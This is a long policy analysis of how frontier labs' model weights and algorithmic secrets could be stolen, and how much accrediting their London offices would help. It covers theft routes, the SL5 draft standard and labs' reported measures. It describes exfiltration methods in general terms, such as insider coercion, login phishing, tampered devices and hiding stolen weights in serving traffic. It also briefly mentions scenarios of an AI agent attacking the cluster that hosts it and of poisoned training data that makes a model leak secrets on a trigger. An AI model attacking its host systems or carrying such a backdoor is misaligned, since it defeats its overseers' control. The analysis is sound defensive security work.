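A data centre's power capacity is a poor guide to how many copies of a model it holds. A recent Nvidia rack, which links 72 chips, draws roughly 120 kilowatts and has enough memory for several terabytes of weights, so a single rack could hold a complete copy of a terabyte-sized model. The first Monarch building would have power for more than 3,000 such racks, even allowing for cooling. A country could therefore host less than a thousandth of a lab's computing power and still have a full copy of its best model. DeepMind's British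 offices used enough energy in 2024 to run six of these racks, although ordinary office use probably accounts for most of it. The accounts make a training cluster there implausible, but they don't rule out a single copy of a model.

Outsiders can also learn more from contracts about where a lab will run its models than about where it runs them now. The Monarch chips will not start running until late 2027, so the August deal does not show where Anthropic keeps weights today. The deals reported in newspapers are also the largest, partly because they need outside investors. A cloud company that sets aside a few racks in an existing building to serve a lab's model has no such reason to announce it.

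The premise that weights are held in US data centres is strong for the copies that labs use in training, which need enormous clusters. It is weaker for inference copies, which can be anywhere a cloud company has suitable chips. Some inference copies may already be in Britain, which matters for a British accreditor.

### Customer data, processing and weights in Britain

Banks, hospitals and government departments often want their data to stay in the country, so AI companies offer "data residency", a term that can cover quite different arrangements.

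Suppose an employee of a British bank asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. If the provider promises only to store data in Britain, it keeps the contract and the conversation in a British data centre, but it may still send the text to chips in the United States to produce the summary. The model's weights therefore need not leave the United States.

If a provider promises to process a request in Britain, British chips must produce the response, so they must hold an inference copy of the model's weights in memory. A lab or cloud company could also load weights onto British chips to serve customers in France or run its own tests, without offering British customers anything. A data-residency promise that covers only storage does not require any weights to be in Britain.

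OpenAI lets UK customers of its business services and API store their content on servers in Britain, according to the blog of Zero G Talent, a recruitment firm and a weak source for a technical point. OpenAI agreed to this as part of its partnership with the British government. The reported offer concerns storage, so it is not evidence that OpenAI keeps a copy of its model weights in Britain for inference.

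The evidence for weights being held in Britain is stronger for Google. TechRadar's *More sovereignty and protection* reports that, at a 2025 event at DeepMind's London offices, Google expanded a UK programme that already let cloud customers have requests to Gemini 1.5 Flash processed in Britain. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said that Google hosted models in Britain so that customers could "train and serve models right here". Unless he was speaking loosely, copies of at least one Gemini model were on chips in Britain. But Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small, fast model and is now old, so a promise covering it does not show that Google keeps its largest current models in Britain.

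Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and Amazon offers Anthropic's through its Bedrock service. Both companies have data centres in southern England. By 2024, Microsoft's documentation listed its UK South region for some OpenAI models, and Amazon's listed London for models in the Claude 3 family. These listings suggest that all three labs have had inference copies in Britain, in buildings that the labs did not run.

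A cloud company may list a model as available in its London region but forward requests made there to whichever region has spare chips. Microsoft and Amazon both sell services that work this way, along with others that keep processing in one place. A listing is therefore weaker evidence that a model runs in London than a commitment to process requests there. The companies also change their lists often, so an entry from 2024 or 2025 does not establish what was running in late 2026.

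In late 2026, some of each lab's models probably run in British data centres, while the largest probably run mostly elsewhere. Google's 2025 commitment is the best evidence that some models run in Britain, but there is no firm evidence on where the largest ones run. The British copies would be on the premises of Google's cloud business, Microsoft or Amazon, so clearance for the labs' own offices would not cover them.

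| Lab | Staff in London | Known training sites | Evidence of inference copies in the UK | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Probably 1,200 to 2,000; moving to Google's new King's Cross headquarters | Oklahoma, for the older PaLM model; several unnamed data centres for the first Gemini models | Google offered UK processing for Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2025 | Where Google trains its current models, and whether the largest ones run in Britain |
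| Anthropic | Just over 200, including about 60 safety researchers; new Euston office for about 800 | Project Rainier, centred on Indiana; Monarch in West Virginia from late 2027, for unspecified uses | Amazon listed London for Claude 3 models by 2024 | The sites for Theseus; whether requests made through London are processed there; whether Nscale staff in London could reach the Monarch machines |
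| OpenAI | About 200, including around 30 researchers; new King's Cross office for 544 from 2027 | Abilene, Texas | Microsoft listed its UK South region for some OpenAI models by 2024; OpenAI's own UK offer, as reported, covers only storage | Which current models Microsoft runs in Britain, and where OpenAI keeps backups |

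## Which theft routes pass through a research office

A thief who wants a model held mainly in American data centres could recruit someone who works in London, attack the cluster directly, or break into a company that the lab relies on. Accrediting a London office can only help against attacks that pass through it.

### A catalogue of attacks

RAND's 2024 study, which set out the five security levels, also lists 38 methods that could help someone steal model weights. They range from guessing passwords to seizing a data centre with soldiers. RAND included a method if it found evidence that attackers had used it successfully on real systems, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases of its use that had never become public.

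The experts also scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Each score estimates the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security, not how often attackers try. The catalogue therefore shows which routes exist, but not what share of thefts would begin in an office. Counting the entries would not give that share, because bribery and a military takeover each count as one entry. Public reports of attacks would not fill the gap either, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

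The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, and they agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. They disagreed widely about physical break-ins, spies who work through people, and tampering with suppliers, which include the threats a secure office is meant to stop. Expert support is therefore firmer for measures aimed at staff than for measures aimed at the building.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the catalogue to algorithmic secrets with help from 20 experts. It lists 44 methods, six of them new.

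### Attacks that can start in London

An adversary may find it easier to recruit an employee than to hack the lab. He often starts by building a professional relationship with her while hiding who he is. He may offer her money, or persuade her to break what looks like a minor rule, then tell her it was a serious offence and threaten to report her unless she keeps helping. A patient state can also train its own candidate and help him get hired, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe as costly but highly effective.

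Stealing an employee's login takes much less effort. RAND reported that criminals could subscribe, for $400 a month, to a service that sends fake login pages and gets past common two-step checks. Hardware security keys resist this trick because they respond only to the genuine site. An attacker who obtains a working login can use it from anywhere, unless the lab also checks the device.

An attacker who tampers with a laptop can get past some of these checks by acting through a machine the lab trusts. A $180 USB cable can hide a chip that gives an attacker remote control of the computer it is plugged into. The tampering can happen outside the office. Intelligence services can reach devices in hotel rooms or during airport inspections, and the thieves who breached the password company LastPass got in through an employee's home computer.

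Listening devices could not capture a terabyte of weights, but they could pick up something small that gives access to them, such as a password. Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad showed in 2023 that software could often work out a password from the sound of typing recorded by a nearby phone.

A burglar in the office could steal laptops or fit devices that record keystrokes. The burglar should find no weights if the lab stores them only on servers. However, RAND lists stray copies as a separate route, because a researcher may forget to delete a temporary copy and the security team may never know it exists.

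### Attacks that avoid the office

An attacker can get in through flaws in the cluster's own software without involving anyone in London. AI systems depend on a great deal of code from outside the lab, and in 2024 RAND judged this code less secure than the software most engineers were used to. Researchers were still finding serious flaws in the drivers that operate AI chips, and experts expected capable states to hold stocks of flaws unknown to the software's makers.

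An adversary could also tamper with the chips, servers or building equipment before they reach the data centre, or bribe a technician or pose as a cleaner or repairman once they are installed. Encrypting the stored files is not a complete defence, because anyone who can touch the machines may be able to attach a device that captures the keys when an authorised user later logs in.

A newer concern is that the model itself might be the attacker. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes scenarios in which an AI system attacks the machines that host it. An agent that writes and runs code inside the cluster already has some access, so it would not need to steal a researcher's.

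Other attacks start at companies that serve the lab. A cloud provider that rents chips to a lab controls the underlying machines, and someone who breaches the provider may gain that control. Labs may also use an outside company to confirm who is logging in. An attacker who can forge that company's approvals can use any employee's account, including that of a London researcher who has made no mistake. Thieves who breached one such company, Okta, in 2022 could reach 366 of its customers.

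A rival can imitate a model without breaking into anything, by sending the public service a very large number of questions and training a new model on the answers. This method, called distillation, produces a model that behaves similarly without copying the weights. The experts disagreed about whether questions alone could recover the weights, with some calling it very easy and others obviously infeasible.

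### What each protection would block

The table rates how much of each route four kinds of protection would block if the thief wanted weights.

A *cleared building* here has barriers, visitor controls and official inspections across the whole office. *Vetted staff* means the government has vetted every researcher. Both definitions assume wider protection than the British rules would provide, because those rules would cover only the classified work and the people who do it. A *hardened access path* combines hardware keys, company-controlled devices, narrow permissions and a second person's approval for sensitive actions. A *hardened cluster* has guards, encryption that protects the weights even while the chips are using them, and strict limits on what anyone can copy out.

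The ratings are judgements based on how each attack works. They are not RAND's feasibility scores, which measure attackers and not defences.

| Route to the weights | Cleared building | Vetted staff | Hardened access path | Hardened cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribed or coerced researcher | Little | Some | Most | Most |
| Stolen login | None | None | Most | Most |
| Tampered laptop | Some | Little | Some | Most |
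| Listening device in the office | Most | None | Most | Most |
| Break-in at the office | Most | None | Most | Most |
| Flaw in the cluster's software | None | None | Little | Some |
| Tampered chips or equipment | None | None | None | Some |
| Bribed data-centre worker | None | None | None | Most |
| Break-in at the data centre | None | None | None | Most |
| AI agent attacking its own cluster | None | None | Some | Some |
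| Breached cloud provider | None | None | None | Some |
| Breached sign-in company | None | None | Little | Most |
| Distillation through the public service | None | None | None | Little |

A cleared building protects well against burglars and listening devices. But a hardened access path also stops most of those attacks, because a thief with only a password or a stolen laptop still lacks the employee's key and a colleague's approval. A lab that had already hardened its access path would therefore gain little extra protection for the weights by clearing the building.

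An attack through a tampered laptop is harder to stop. An attacker who controls the machine can wait until the researcher has logged in and touched her security key, then act in her name. A cleared building could keep strangers away from the laptop during office hours, and vetting schemes often come with travel rules that reduce the risk abroad. Neither protects the laptop much if she takes it home every evening.

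Vetting the London office's staff would not protect against a bribed data-centre worker, because he works for a different employer in another country. The American operator may vet its own staff, but British accreditation would not require it.

A breach of the sign-in company defeats most of the checks on the access path because they rely on that company to confirm who is logging in. A second check run by the lab itself would help if it did not depend on the same company.

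The hardened cluster stops most of the attacks because nearly every theft of weights ends with the weights leaving a cluster. A strict limit on copying weights out of the cluster applies equally to a burglar with a stolen key, a bribed researcher and an impostor. It is less reliable against software flaws, tampered chips and capable AI agents, because these may defeat the system enforcing it. However, RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether output limits work and how badly they would disrupt research. The lab would also have to protect every cluster that holds a copy, including those cloud companies use to serve customers.

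Gekker and colleagues offer some independent support for concentrating on the cluster. They asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security. Encryption that protects models while they run ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights ranked eighth. Staff vetting adapted to AI labs was also on the list but did not make the top ten, and none of the top ten concerns offices.

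This is only weak evidence against securing offices, because the ranking covered all of AI security, including how to write safer code and control AI agents. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI labs, and they disclose that the company could profit from several of the recommendations. Independent reviewers looked for signs that this conflict of interest had influenced the paper.

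### One employee who can reach the weights

Suppose an engineer in London works on making models run faster, and his account can read the weight files on an American cluster. Someone who claims to be a consultant pays him to talk about the industry for an hour, then pays him again for an internal document. The consultant then threatens to tell his employer about the document unless he copies the weights.

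With no special security, the engineer could steal the weights in at least three ways. He could download them to a machine in the office and carry them out on a pocket-sized drive. He could log in from home and download them there. Or he could have the cluster send them to storage that the consultant has rented, perhaps also in the United States. The last method takes a short typed command, and the weights never enter Britain.

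Even if the London office is accredited, the barriers let the engineer in because he works there. If the lab bans personal drives and searches people as they leave, it may catch him carrying the weights out, but he could still download them at home. To stop that, the lab would have to refuse connections from outside the office. Even then, he could send the weights elsewhere from his approved desk.

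Vetting gives the lab a better chance because it works earlier. Officials might have learned about debts that made the engineer easy to bribe, and a good personnel scheme would encourage him to report the first suspicious approach. But vetting only makes betrayal less likely and doesn't rule it out. Robert Hanssen, for example, spied for money while he was an FBI agent.

The lab's best protection is to withhold that permission from the engineer. RAND's basic measures at SL1 include the principle of least privilege, under which each account should have only the access its owner's work requires. The engineer needs to know how quickly the model runs after each change, and a well-designed tool could load the weights, run the test and return only the timings. RAND says most uses of weights do not require the freedom to read the whole file.

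Giving fewer people access also leaves fewer people worth bribing. Suppose each person with access had a one in 1,000 chance per year of giving in to a bribe or threat. If 300 people could copy the weights, there would be about a 26% chance each year that at least one of them gave in. With 20 people, it would be about 2%. These figures are invented, and the real improvement would be smaller because a determined adversary would concentrate on the 20. Requiring two people to approve each copy would help further, since the adversary would then have to recruit both.

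Least privilege has to cover more than researchers. RAND's experts were especially worried about operations and legal staff who hold emergency access to encryption keys, because that access bypasses many other defences and some of them know little about technology. A lab could restrict its researchers' access and still leave the weights exposed through a rarely used emergency account.

An assessor for a British Facility Security Clearance (FSC) could examine who enters the London office, but the permissions that decide whether an engineer there can copy the weights are set on the company's own systems. The lab could narrow those permissions now, without a clearance or a sponsor.

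### Why algorithmic secrets are different

Even if the lab removes the engineer's permission to read the weights, he still knows how to make models run faster. That knowledge is an algorithmic secret, and the consultant might pay well for it.

Such knowledge can save a rival a lot of computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival a year behind on methods could steal them and need only about a third as much computing for the same result.

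Five of the six methods added to the catalogue involve watching, overhearing or talking to people. Spies can watch from outside the building, hide cameras or microphones inside it, or read a screen over someone's shoulder. They can also draw out information in a friendly conversation or get it from people who have left the company. The sixth method is to corrupt a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets when given a particular trigger.

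These routes are at most early steps towards stealing weights, but any of them could be enough to steal a training method. The attention mechanism used in transformer models is one of the most important ideas in modern AI, yet workshop participants thought it was compact enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

A cleared office would block some of these thefts and do nothing about others.

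| Route to algorithmic secrets | What the thief could get | How much a cleared office would block |
|---|---|---|
| Watching screens or whiteboards through a window | Code, charts and sketches | Most |
| Hidden microphone or camera in a meeting room | Discussions of what worked and what failed | Most |
| Reading a screen over someone's shoulder in the office | Whatever the researcher has open | Some |
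| Bribed or coerced researcher | What she remembers, and any copies she can take | Little |
| Stolen login to the company's code store | Code and documents | None |
| Coding assistant with too much access | Code from projects that the user may not open | None |
| Conversation at a conference or dinner | An idea, or the news that one failed | None |
| Former employee | What he remembers | None |

A lab may let its internal AI coding assistant read all of the company's code so that it gives better help. The assistant might then repeat parts of a restricted project to an employee whose own account cannot open that project, and the employee might not realise that anything had gone wrong.

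Ordinary offices are poorly protected against simple observation. In a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute, a data security research firm, testers tried to collect sensitive information by looking around offices at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. AI labs may well be more careful than those companies were, but the information on their researchers' screens is also more valuable.

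Site accreditation suits these threats much better than it suits the theft of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels for algorithmic secrets, and the higher levels depend heavily on the workplace. At the third level, the lab stops outsiders from seeing in through the windows, makes staff clear their desks and bans removable drives. The fourth adds soundproof rooms, shielding against radio signals and checks on people as they leave. At the fifth, all sensitive work takes place at approved secure sites, and some secrets are open only to staff with a government clearance or an equivalent check. Those sites need specialised construction and strict accreditation, which can take years.

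Defence contractors and other security-conscious firms already use measures like those at the third level, so an FSC would probably bring part of a lab's office to about that standard, if the lab chose to keep its secrets in that part.

Most of the experts with backgrounds in intelligence thought that shielding and soundproofing were essential against states, while some from conventional cyber security doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. Each group may have been judging by the attacks it had seen. Workshop participants repeatedly ranked human spying as the most pressing problem, and they also worried about employees who give secrets away in casual conversation without noticing. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and they may not know which details the company considers secret.

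Protecting a London office also helps less if the same secrets are available elsewhere. If a hundred people in San Francisco know a London team's method, a spy who finds the London office too difficult can target them instead. The code and documents are also on company servers, often in the same American data centres as the weights, so a lab needs a hardened access path and cluster for its secrets as well as its weights.

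The usual answer is to apply least privilege to knowledge by dividing secrets into compartments, so that each person knows only what her work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this the central principle of their scheme, and at the fifth level nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They admit that this is especially hard in AI research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

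A secure London office would have more to protect if the lab compartmentalised its research. If only a London team knew the details of a new training method, anyone who wanted them would have to target that team or the servers that store its work. OpenAI's plan for London researchers to own key parts of its model development could lead to this kind of separation. But teams elsewhere have to use what London develops, and the lab would have to decide how much to tell them.

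## How a secured office could work with a distant cluster

A lab could protect its London researchers' work on an American cluster by treating the two sites as parts of one closed system. The fullest public plan for such a system is the draft standard for SL5, the security level meant to withstand the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a group founded a year earlier. The acknowledgements list the head of information security at OpenAI, the deputy head at Anthropic and a former head at Google DeepMind, though being listed does not imply endorsement of the whole document.

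The task force plans for an attacker with about 1,000 skilled people, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to spend on one target. It mainly has in mind a lab close to automating its own AI research, when the lab's best model would be worth more for internal work than as a product. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetting, and leaves many ordinary controls to later versions. The aim is for labs to start preparing now, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could move to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

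### A closed network with enclaves inside it

Under the draft, all work on the lab's most sensitive models takes place on a separate network, the SL5 Network. It is air-gapped, meaning that none of its machines connects to the internet or any other outside network. It can still cover several sites, because private encrypted links join the data centres to one another and to remote offices (the draft's example is San Francisco).

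This network contains one or more weight enclaves. The protected weights are used only there, whether for training, fine-tuning, running the model or studying its inner workings. Each enclave has to fit in one building. A lab may have enclaves in several buildings but may not connect them directly, so it has to carry a full set of weights between them on an encrypted drive.

The rules on code are much stricter inside an enclave than outside it. A program runs there only if the lab has tested and cryptographically signed it, and the AI chips check the signature first. The draft bans interactive coding in the enclaves, so nobody can type a command, look at the result and type another. On the rest of the SL5 Network, researchers may try out code that has not had full human review. AI models may also write and run experiments there, on confined machines with limited privileges.

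Two people must approve each sensitive operation on the weights, and at least one must be a weight custodian, the most heavily vetted kind of employee. Hardware at the enclave's boundary also limits how fast data can leave.

| Part of the system | What happens there | Rules on code | Could it be in London? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | Training, running and studying the protected models | Only tested and signed programs; no interactive coding | Only if the lab installed suitable chips there |
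| Rest of the SL5 Network | Writing code, running experiments, reading results | Unreviewed code allowed on confined machines | Yes, in a room built to the standard |
| Ordinary company network | Email, sales, work on less sensitive models | The lab's usual rules | Yes |

### A London office built to the draft

Any device that can reach protected information over the network, whether in an office or a data centre, has to be inside a Red Zone, a hardened area with no gaps in its walls, floor or ceiling. A London office that did not meet this standard would get no connection. Part of a building can be a Red Zone while the rest stays an ordinary office, as long as the ordinary part has no network path to anything protected.

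The construction rules would make a Red Zone an unusual place to do research. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, and then they must be shielded and must not open. The walls must muffle speech. Shielding must stop radio signals from escaping, and power equipment must prevent a spy from learning anything from the electricity supply. If staff leave sensitive material out in the room, guards must be able to answer an alarm within five minutes, which in central London probably means having guards in the building.

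A researcher working on a new training method would leave her phone and laptop outside and take none of her work home. She would enter through a mantrap, a small space between two locked doors where the system checks one person at a time. Her computer would be wired to the wall. She could not hold a video call with colleagues in San Francisco, because the draft bans cameras, microphones and conferencing equipment from Red Zones. She could test an idea quickly on a smaller, less sensitive model, but to try it on the protected one she would have to get her code tested and signed, and a typing mistake in the code could mean repeating the process.

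These rules would prevent a spy from tampering with an employee's computer at home or on a trip, which a cleared building alone would not do.

The draft's entry rules look much less practical for an office. Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels, and only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including staff at the fourth level, needs a top-level escort throughout, and two authorised people must be present at all times. But the top level is meant for weight custodians, who would presumably be few. A London team of 30 researchers would need either custodian vetting for everyone or constant escorts. The rule makes more sense for a machine room that people visit occasionally, and a later version may well relax it for offices.

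The lab would vet staff itself. Staff would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, and the lab would check it against sources that a company may lawfully consult. It would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The paper acknowledges that private vetting is limited and that SL5 may need government help. It also leaves unsolved how to screen people who are not American citizens and staff at international offices, who make up most of the workforce at a London lab.

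### Who would approve the office

The draft takes its building rules from Intelligence Community Directive 705, the American government's standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. A British FSC would not count towards meeting them. Thiergart and colleagues also have the lab's chief security officer or the site's security manager, rather than the government, decide whether a Red Zone meets the standard.

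A private lab can use this arrangement without the classified contract or government sponsor that an FSC would require. Its weakness is that the person who certifies the room works for the company that wants to use it. The paper leaves open whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A British inspector could provide some independence, but would be checking the office against British rules, which somebody would first have to compare with the American ones.

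### The link across the Atlantic

Traffic between sites has to pass through at least two encryption devices made by different companies. The first device encrypts the data, the second encrypts the result, and two matching devices decrypt it at the other end. If a spy knows of a flaw in one company's device, the other company's device still protects the data. Both have to pass the third of four levels in a US government testing standard. Government contractors can use stronger devices certified by the National Security Agency, which may be preferable if the government cooperates.

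One of the three open questions that Thiergart and colleagues highlight is whether anyone can adequately secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryption devices in series. They mean links between enclaves, which would carry the huge volumes of data needed to train one model at several sites. A link to an office carries far less data, but a state could tap it in the same places.

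A state that compromised the link to London could read the traffic, including code, results and discussions of what worked. It could also impersonate the London researcher and send commands to the cluster. Those commands would still be subject to the signing rules, a second person's approval and the limit on outbound data, all of which operate at the American end. The weights would therefore still have several protections, but any secrets in the traffic would already be exposed.

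The draft also requires all enclave traffic leaving a Red Zone to travel through a protected distribution system, which uses hardened conduit and alarmed carriers to keep people away from the cables. The American standard for intelligence facilities requires this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft extends it to encrypted traffic, including traffic between buildings.

Read literally, the rule would prevent any enclave traffic from reaching London, because nobody can lay alarmed conduit across the Atlantic. It would also block traffic between a data centre in Texas and an office in San Francisco, though offices like that are plainly expected to take part. Elsewhere, the draft describes the cable protection as being for "nearby connections", which suggests that the rule was meant for buildings on the same site.

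The lab could probably satisfy the wording with a relay. The researcher's question would go to a server on the wider SL5 Network, in the same Red Zone as the enclave. That server would pass the question into the enclave, collect the answer and send it to London. Enclave traffic would then stay at the American site and only the wider network's traffic would cross the ocean, although the answer would still travel over the same submarine cable. Version 0.1 does not specify whether an answer stops being enclave traffic once another server has handled it, and a London office's access to a protected model could depend on that definition.

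### What a bandwidth cap protects

The outbound bandwidth cap is meant to keep the weights in the enclave even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft. It works because weights are large and most useful outputs are small. It applies only to data going out, so the lab can send code and training data in at full speed.

The three labs do not publish the size of their models, so the table uses an open model with a published size of about 1.05 trillion parameters (individual weights). Stored at one byte each, these take up 8.4 trillion bits. The table shows how long a thief with the whole link to himself would need to copy the model at different speeds. It also gives times for copying a tenth of the model, because RAND advised assuming that a thief might need no more than that. For comparison, it includes a one-megabyte note describing a training method.

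| Outbound limit | Whole model | A tenth of the model | One-megabyte note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 20 minutes | 14 minutes | Under a hundredth of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 97 days | 10 days | 8 seconds |
| 25 kilobits per second | 10.7 years | 13 months | 5 minutes |
| 1 kilobit per second | 266 years | 27 years | 2 hours 13 minutes |

A limit of one megabit per second mainly delays a theft. A competent security team has time to notice something in ninety-seven days, but may not in ten. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to work even if nobody notices the theft, which requires a limit low enough that the model would be outdated before the thief had finished copying it. On these figures, that means tens of kilobits per second or less. The researchers leave each lab to choose a limit according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

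A lower cap also restricts legitimate work. Text takes roughly 32 bits per token, so an AI agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 1.6 kilobits per second. A cap of one megabit per second would let about 600 such agents send everything they write out of the enclave, while a cap of 25 kilobits per second would let only 15 do so. Thirty researchers in London who mostly read charts and short answers could probably manage with either cap.

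A lab that had automated much of its research might run 10,000 agents, which together would need 16 megabits per second. At that rate, the whole model could leave in six days. The cap would therefore be hardest to work under for the kind of lab that Thiergart and colleagues had in mind. They suggest ways to send less, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, or having the protected model send out only a plan for a weaker model to carry out on the wider network. They acknowledge that the cap works only if the models are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary.

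A cap loose enough to allow useful work will not stop a note about a training method. But the method would probably never be in the enclave, because researchers write their code and notes on the wider network. The air gap protects those files, since a thief cannot email them from a network with no outside connection. He would have to photograph the screen, print the file or remember it, and he could do any of these in London. Algorithmic secrets therefore depend mainly on the Red Zone around the office, while the enclave mainly protects the weights.

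The cap does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the data centre either. The guards and the two-person rules have to prevent that.

### Fewer places with weights

Each cap limits only one enclave. If a lab kept the same model in ten enclaves, each capped at one megabit per second, a thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth from each and have the whole model in ten days instead of 97. Every extra site also needs its own guards, custodians and hardware. The design therefore works best with the weights in as few buildings as possible.

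Scher and Thiergart (2024) reached the same conclusion in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which examines how governments could check that a rival was keeping to a treaty on AI. They suggested monitoring every running copy of a model by using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, then watching that data centre closely. They also considered groups of chips, for example 128, with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. Such a group could answer questions, which takes little bandwidth, but could not usefully join other groups to train a model, because training requires the chips to exchange enormous amounts of data.

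Commercial labs are under pressure to do the opposite. Anthropic is renting more data centres, and all three companies serve customers through cloud providers in several countries. A copy that serves the public cannot run under a very low cap on outgoing data. If 100,000 people used it at once and each received 50 tokens a second, the traffic would be 160 megabits per second. A thief who hid stolen weights in one per cent of that traffic could take the whole model in about two months.

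The draft avoids this problem by excluding the public. Outsiders cannot reach any system on the SL5 Network, so it could hold a model that the lab used only internally, but not one on sale. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart asked whether a lab could keep serving a model at SL5. Once a lab released a protected model, it would have copies outside the enclaves, under weaker protection. The secured London office and its enclave could therefore protect only models that the lab had not released.

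In the same talk, Thiergart said that labs sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, although she expected this to become rarer. She named no company, but if this was true of any lab with a London office, some weights may have been in Britain on a device that staff could take out of the building.

### What the labs report doing

Anthropic has described several measures that resemble parts of the draft. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and staff computers could run only approved programs. The company also had what it called preliminary controls on outbound bandwidth, which restricted the flow of data from the environments that held the weights and let security systems block suspicious traffic.

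Anthropic gave the same reason for limiting bandwidth as the later draft, but its aim was more modest. It hoped eventually to set limits so low that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being detected, while the draft's cap is supposed to work even if nobody detects the theft. Anthropic aimed its 2025 controls mainly at skilled non-state attackers and published no speed limits. It reported that setting up the controls had the side benefit of forcing it to work out how data was leaving its systems.

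OpenAI's security measures are known mostly from the press. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company kept some of its technology on offline computers, required fingerprint scans to enter certain office areas, and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them. This resembles the draft's separation of offices and networks, although a fingerprint scanner gives much less protection than a sealed room with a mantrap.

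Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its completed and abandoned targets, describes a February plan to imitate, on a very small scale, how its main work would run under extreme security. The plan included isolated networks, physical security and "green lines", limited connections for remote staff. A London researcher's link to an SL5 cluster would most resemble a green line. In May the company postponed the first phase's deadline from that month to the end of September to put the resources into other security improvements first. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

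Anthropic (2026) reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had finished the first phase by October, having built a prototype and examined the systems that would take longest to change. Most of the work went into running tasks in isolated environments to measure how much the isolation would reduce productivity, but the company did not publish the figures. It had not concentrated on physical security, and its update gives no results for green lines. It said it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future and had begun putting some of the necessary controls into everyday use.

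This is good evidence that at least one lab takes isolation seriously enough to build it, but weak evidence about offices, because physical security and remote connections would matter most in London. Anthropic also removes some details from the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, so it may have done more than it reports. Under the 2026 version of its safety policy, it treats the roadmap's items as public goals, not hard commitments. One of its new goals, due in July 2027, includes better physical security at data centres, which it says matters more as it builds its own.

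### Cost and lost research speed

Thiergart herself raised several of the objections to SL5 in *Security*, ten months before the draft appeared. She said that the strict compartments of American intelligence programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She added that government clearances took too long, that many of the labs' technical staff were not American citizens, and that engineers would not agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

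The draft addresses the last of these by allowing remote offices. An engineer can stay in San Francisco, and in principle in London, if she is willing to work in a Red Zone. She might refuse, since that means working in a windowless room without her phone, and other labs in the city would hire her.

The proposal relies on the division between the enclaves and the wider network to keep researchers productive. They can try things quickly outside the enclave, and only code that touches protected weights has to go through slow testing and signing. This would help somebody developing a reward scheme, who can work out most of the problems on a smaller model. It would help much less with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because that work involves inspecting the weights and deciding what to look at next. Anthropic has around 60 safety researchers in London, and any who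 do this kind of work on its best model would lose the interactive tools they depend on. The proposal aims for both security and efficient research, and it invites the labs to suggest better arrangements.

Training across several data centres would suffer more. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models that way. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be impossible under their rules or need a very different approach. Their one example, which they call speculative, is for sites to exchange training updates once a day on physical drives. An update with one byte for each weight would be as large as the model, and sending it at a capped rate of one megabit per second would take 97 days.

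The chips are not ready either. The draft requires AI chips that decrypt the weights only internally and hide them from the computer controlling the chips. Thiergart and colleagues write that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on that computer's processor for part of this protection, and that makers of commercial chips do not promise resistance to physical attacks. Because new features take years to design, they want labs to start negotiating with manufacturers early.

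A lab may not recover the cost of all this from customers. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposed a national programme in the United States covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. He wants the American government and industry to have the option of SL5 in case it becomes strategically important. A programme with that purpose would presumably pay for American data centres before it paid for an office in London.

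Whether this can happen in time is still disputed. Thiergart and colleagues want the option ready by 2028 or 2029. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027, which is roughly the situation the standard is meant for. The task force replies that a lab can shorten the wait only by starting the slowest parts now. MATS, a research training programme, reports that Thiergart has founded a company building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs. She therefore has an interest in the idea succeeding, but the mock sites could produce the first outside evidence of what the rules cost.

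## What recorded thefts and leaks show

Court files and press reports describe a few thefts and leaks at AI companies, some of them alleged by the companies. Most involve employees who already had access.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The fullest account comes from the American prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He worked in California on software that helps AI chips run efficiently in Google's data centres. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential plans for the chips and the programs that manage them.

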